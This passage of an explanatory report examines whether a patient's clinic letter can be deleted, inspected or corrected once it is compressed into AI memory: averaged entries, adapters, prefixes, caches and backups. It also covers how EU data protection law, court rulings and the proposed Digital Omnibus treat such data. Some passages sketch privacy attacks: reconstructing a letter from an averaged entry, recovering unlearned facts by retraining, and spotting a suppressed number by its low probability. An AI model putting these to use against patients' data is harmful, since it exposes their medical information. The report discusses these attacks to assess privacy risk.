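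Deletion is harder if the bank was full and MAC averaged two letters into one entry. If φ_C stands for the vectors from Ms Calloway's letter and φ_O for those from another patient's, the bank holds only

m = (φ_C + φ_O) / 2

Deleting m would also delete the other patient's letter. The clinic could encode that letter again and store φ_O in place of m, but only if it still has the text. Averaging also gives Ms Calloway little protection from someone who has the other letter and the encoder. They can compute φ_O and obtain φ_C = 2m − φ_O, apart from rounding errors.

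Subtraction can also help the clinic delete a letter. If a system adds a separate adapter for each letter to a weight matrix, giving W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ and so on, it can remove one letter by subtracting that letter's product. An adapter trained on the whole archive has a single product, BA, shaped by every letter, so there is no separate product to subtract for one letter. Learned prefixes have the same problem. Hardalov and colleagues point out that when one prefix holds a whole collection, changing a single document means encoding everything again.

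Even separate files may not be fully independent. Hardalov and colleagues train different patients' prefixes together so that the model learns to find the right one when several are loaded. Other patients' prefixes can therefore be loaded during a training question about Ms Calloway, and the training step may adjust them too. Deleting her prefix would not undo any changes to the others, and it is unknown whether those changes would reveal anything about her.

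Training each prefix alone avoids this problem, but the prefixes then interfere with one another when loaded together. With the prefixes of all 20 patients loaded, the model answered 26.0% of questions correctly after separate training and 77.8% after joint training. With only the right patient's prefix loaded, the scores were much closer, at 73.6% after separate training and 79.0% after joint training. A clinic that wanted clean deletion could therefore train the prefixes separately and load one at a time.

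A clinic can't rely on later training to overwrite a letter either, even though adapters trained on one document after another answer badly about the earlier ones. In Zheng and colleagues' test on stories, a small model scored 26.5 for word overlap just after its adapter had learned the story it was asked about, and 6.6 after the adapter had learned one more. But the model scored 12.3 with no adapter, so the extra training had also damaged its ability to answer, and the low score doesn't show that the first story was gone. If the clinic kept earlier versions of the adapter, those would still contain the letter.

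### Every copy of the clinic letter

Deleting the adapter is only one step. The table lists the copies that a clinic might hold after using the methods described so far.

| Copy | Where it comes from | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Original letter | The clinic's files and any chat where staff pasted it | Delete each file and message |
| Text chunks and embeddings | The search index | Delete every chunk and its embedding |
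| Summaries and saved facts | The assistant's memory | Delete or rewrite all that draw on the letter |
| Generated questions and answers | Training of an adapter or prefix | Delete them from the training data |
| KV caches | Answering questions, or training an adapter | Delete them or wait until they expire |
| Separate adapter or prefix | Compression of the letter | Delete the file and its earlier versions |
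| Averaged entry | A memory bank that was full | Encode the other letters in it again |
| Shared adapter | Training on the whole archive | Train it again without the letter |
| Logs | Questions and answers about the patient | Delete the entries that mention her |
| Backups | Routine copying of all the above | Wait until they expire, or destroy their encryption key |
| Copies held by others | Cloud servers and outside tools | Ask each recipient to delete them |

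Some of these copies are easy to overlook because they exist only to support the compressed memory. Zheng and colleagues compute a KV cache of each document before training its adapter and reuse the cache throughout training. Hardalov and colleagues find the right prefix by searching an ordinary index of text chunks and looking up which document each chunk came from. A clinic using this second method would still have the full text in the index, even if it described its memory as a set of prefixes.

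A deletion can fail if a copy is missed. In the tests, about a fifth of the planted codes survived in summaries after researchers had removed them from the original messages. If the clinic has a computer failure and restores a backup made before the deletion, it also restores Ms Calloway's adapter, so it needs a list of past deletions to repeat. That list should identify the deleted files without including their contents.

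### Retraining and unlearning

The most reliable way to remove a letter from a shared adapter is to train a new adapter from scratch on the remaining letters. The new adapter has never processed the deleted letter, so it can't reveal anything that appeared only there. But the clinic needs the text of the remaining letters to do this. If it deleted the originals to protect its patients, it can no longer remove one patient's data without discarding the whole adapter.

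Dividing the archive into groups reduces the retraining needed after a deletion. If 10,000 letters are split into 20 equal groups, each with its own adapter, deleting one letter means retraining one adapter on the other 499 letters in its group. Smaller groups need less retraining, and if each letter has its own adapter, the clinic needs none. But an adapter trained on few letters learns less about what patients have in common.

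Approximate unlearning changes the finished adapter instead of replacing it. A simple version continues training with the goal of minimising

L(remaining letters) − μ · L(deleted letter)

where L is the average prediction error and μ sets how strongly the training pushes the model away from the deleted letter. The adapter gets worse at predicting that letter while staying good at the others. The clinic needs the letter's text for this, so it has to unlearn the letter before deleting it. Too little of this training leaves the letter in place, and too much damages the model.

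A model that no longer gives an answer may still hold the information. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger applied unlearning methods to a set of facts, then retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. The remaining facts couldn't be guessed from the ones used in retraining, yet the models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. If a clinic's model had unlearned the letters of 50 patients, a thief who knew what some of the letters said might be able to recover others by retraining the model on the known ones.

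The 88% applies to facts the models learned in their original training. Deeb and Roger found signs that facts learned in a later round of training, as an adapter's documents are, are easier to remove. Their result may therefore overstate the risk for the clinic. It still shows that if a model doesn't give Ms Calloway's phone number when asked after unlearning, that is poor evidence that the number is gone.

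Unlearning can also leave a trace. Models told to protect a secret number sometimes reveal it by avoiding it, and a model trained to make one phone number improbable might do the same. An attacker could notice that the number's probability was unusually low compared with similar numbers.

### Reading and correcting a memory made of numbers

If the clinic stores text, an employee can search for "Calloway", print every result and give her the pages. An adapter can't be searched this way. The employee has to load it into the model and ask questions, and will find only what those questions cover. The model may also invent details, so its answers could include things that aren't in the letter.

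Some systems make this kind of check harder. Zheng and colleagues' system, for example, answers without the chosen adapter if the model is too uncertain about how to begin. An employee who asked about Ms Calloway in an unusual way might get a reply from the base model alone and wrongly conclude that the clinic had nothing about her.

Correction is just as awkward. If the neurologist named the wrong drug, the clinic could fix a text record by replacing one word. In an adapter, no one knows which numbers hold the drug's name, and the same numbers affect other answers. The clinic would have to correct the letter, make a new adapter from it and delete the old one. Doc-to-LoRA can make the new adapter in less than a second, but a shared adapter would need retraining. Removing only her phone number requires the same steps.

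If the clinic has deleted the original letter, it can't use the letter to make a corrected adapter. It could store a note naming the right drug alongside the adapter, but the adapter would still contain the wrong one, and the model might use either.

These difficulties matter legally because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to get a copy of their personal data in a form they can understand and to have inaccurate data corrected. A file of several million numbers would hardly satisfy a request for a copy, so the clinic would do better to keep the letter and supply that.

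### When the GDPR applies to a compressed letter

Suppose the clinic is in the EU. The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means the organisation or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Cost, time and available technology count, so the answer can change as attacks improve.

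The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased, for instance when an organisation no longer needs the data or has used it unlawfully. The organisation normally has a month to respond. One exception covers data that the law requires the organisation to keep. A clinic often has to keep medical records for years, so it could refuse to delete Ms Calloway's letter. But that duty would probably not extend to an adapter made from the letter, and she could ask the clinic to delete the adapter.

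The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that authorities should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It also says that a model can't be anonymous if its developers designed it to provide personal data from its training when someone asks about a specific person. An adapter trained on Ms Calloway's letter so that staff can ask about her fits this description closely.

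The opinion's reasoning would probably also apply to an adapter made by a hypernetwork, although the opinion covers models trained on personal data and a hypernetwork reads the letter without training on it. The EDPB also notes that information can relate to a person even in a format that only machines can read, and an adapter that reveals Ms Calloway's illness contains such information however the clinic produced it.

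A shared adapter that the clinic trained only to learn medical style is a harder case. According to the EDPB, personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody intended this. The model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting that person's data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of someone obtaining it through questions, whether on purpose or by accident.

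Several parts of the opinion correspond to the technical evidence:

- Authorities should consider people who obtain the model itself, including those who were never supposed to have it. A filter on the assistant's answers may help against questions but does nothing about direct extraction.
- Withstanding known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.
- Differential privacy is among the training methods that can support a claim of anonymity.
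- The organisation's records may include the ratio between the amount of training data and the number of parameters. An adapter made from a single letter would do badly on this measure, because it usually has room for far more text than that.

The organisation has to supply the evidence that a model is anonymous. If an authority can't confirm that the measures worked, it may find that the organisation has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A clinic would need to show more than that its adapters contain no readable text. If it showed that a model was anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to running that model, and Ms Calloway could not demand its deletion.

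Data breach law leads to a similar result. An organisation must usually tell people when a data theft puts them at high risk, unless it had made the data unintelligible to the thief, for example by encryption. An adapter for an openly published model is unlikely to qualify, because a thief can download the model, add the adapter and query it.

### Contrary views from Hamburg and Munich

Hamburg's data protection authority had reached a different conclusion from the EDPB's five months earlier, arguing in its July 2024 discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models do not store personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns them into numerical relationships, which in the authority's view no longer refer to a particular person. Merely storing a model would therefore not count as processing personal data. People's rights of access and erasure would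 apply to a system's inputs and outputs, but not to the model.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for a large model trained on billions of pages, where most people leave no recoverable trace. It is much weaker for an adapter trained on a single letter about a patient. Splitting a name into tokens doesn't make it anonymous if the model reliably reproduces the name when someone asks who the patient is. The EDPB's opinion also rejects any general rule that models are anonymous, though both sides agree that an organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data in training.

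In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court found that a model's parameters can contain text. It ruled for GEMA, a society that represents songwriters, in a case against OpenAI about the lyrics of nine German songs. Simple prompts had made OpenAI's models output the lyrics. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that having them in the parameters was a reproduction, even though they were stored only as numerical probabilities.

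The case concerns copyright, so it does not decide what counts as personal data. It also involved famous songs that the models could reproduce, whereas many compressed memories can't reproduce their documents. The judgment was not final when the court issued it, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

### Data that only some holders can link to a person

A cloud company might receive an adapter without knowing whose letter it came from. The closest ruling to this situation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually called EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It gave some of these comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, meaning without the information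 needed to link each comment to its writer. It had not told the writers about this, and several complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions.

The court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who can't reasonably identify the people concerned. But the SRB's duty to inform the people who commented depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments. It could, so the duty applied regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them. The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that the ruling also guides how the GDPR is interpreted, because both laws define personal data identically.

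With DistilledPRAG, the clinic keeps the letters and sends an adapter to a cloud server. The clinic can identify Ms Calloway, so the adapter is personal data for the clinic, and under the court's reasoning the clinic should tell her that a cloud company may receive it. Whether the adapter is also personal data for the cloud company depends on what it reveals. If the model outputs "Ines Calloway" when the company asks for the patient's name, the company can identify her very easily.

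The clinic could remove her name, phone number and other identifying details before making the adapter. The cloud company might then have no reasonable way to identify her, so the adapter might not be personal data for the company. But this protection would come from removing the details, and the same reasoning would apply to the edited letter as plain text. Compression adds to this legal protection only if it removes something that would have identified her.

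### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data rules. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, information would not be personal data for an organisation that lacks reasonable means to identify the person. This would have written a version of the SRB ruling into the GDPR and given cloud companies a stronger argument that the GDPR does not cover adapters without names.

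The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the revised definition of personal data in February 2026. They wanted the definition to state "what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports. The member states also opposed the change and kept the existing definition when they agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the European Union, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

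The member states prefer to clarify pseudonymisation in a new article. According to a Council of the European Union note, the article would move the test of reasonably likely means, now partly in the GDPR's introductory recitals, into its binding text. It would also require an EDPB opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying someone. A June draft, the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), added a paragraph about passing pseudonymised data to someone who has or can obtain the means to identify the person. A cloud company that can query an adapter may be in that position.

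The Commission also proposed a rule on sensitive data, such as health information, that ends up in an AI model despite efforts to keep it out. An organisation that finds such data in a model would have to remove it, according to the text reproduced by CED (2026), an association of European dentists. If removal took disproportionate effort, the organisation could instead stop the model from using the data in its outputs and stop others from obtaining it. The Commission gives the example, quoted by Pinsent Masons, of memorised data that could be removed only by re-engineering the model.

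Under such a rule, what happens to Ms Calloway's data could depend on how it is stored. Deleting a separate adapter takes almost no effort, so an organisation could hardly call it disproportionate. With a shared model, it might argue that retraining was too expensive and install an output filter instead, which would leave her data in the parameters, exposed to anyone who stole them. However, the rule concerns data that gets into a model unintentionally, so a clinic that encodes medical letters on purpose probably could not rely on this exception and would need another legal basis.

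The member states have added safeguards to this part of the proposal, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports, but negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. In early December 2026, Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported that the Parliament had paused its talks because its largest political group was split. The GDPR's existing definition remains in force until the two institutions agree on a text.
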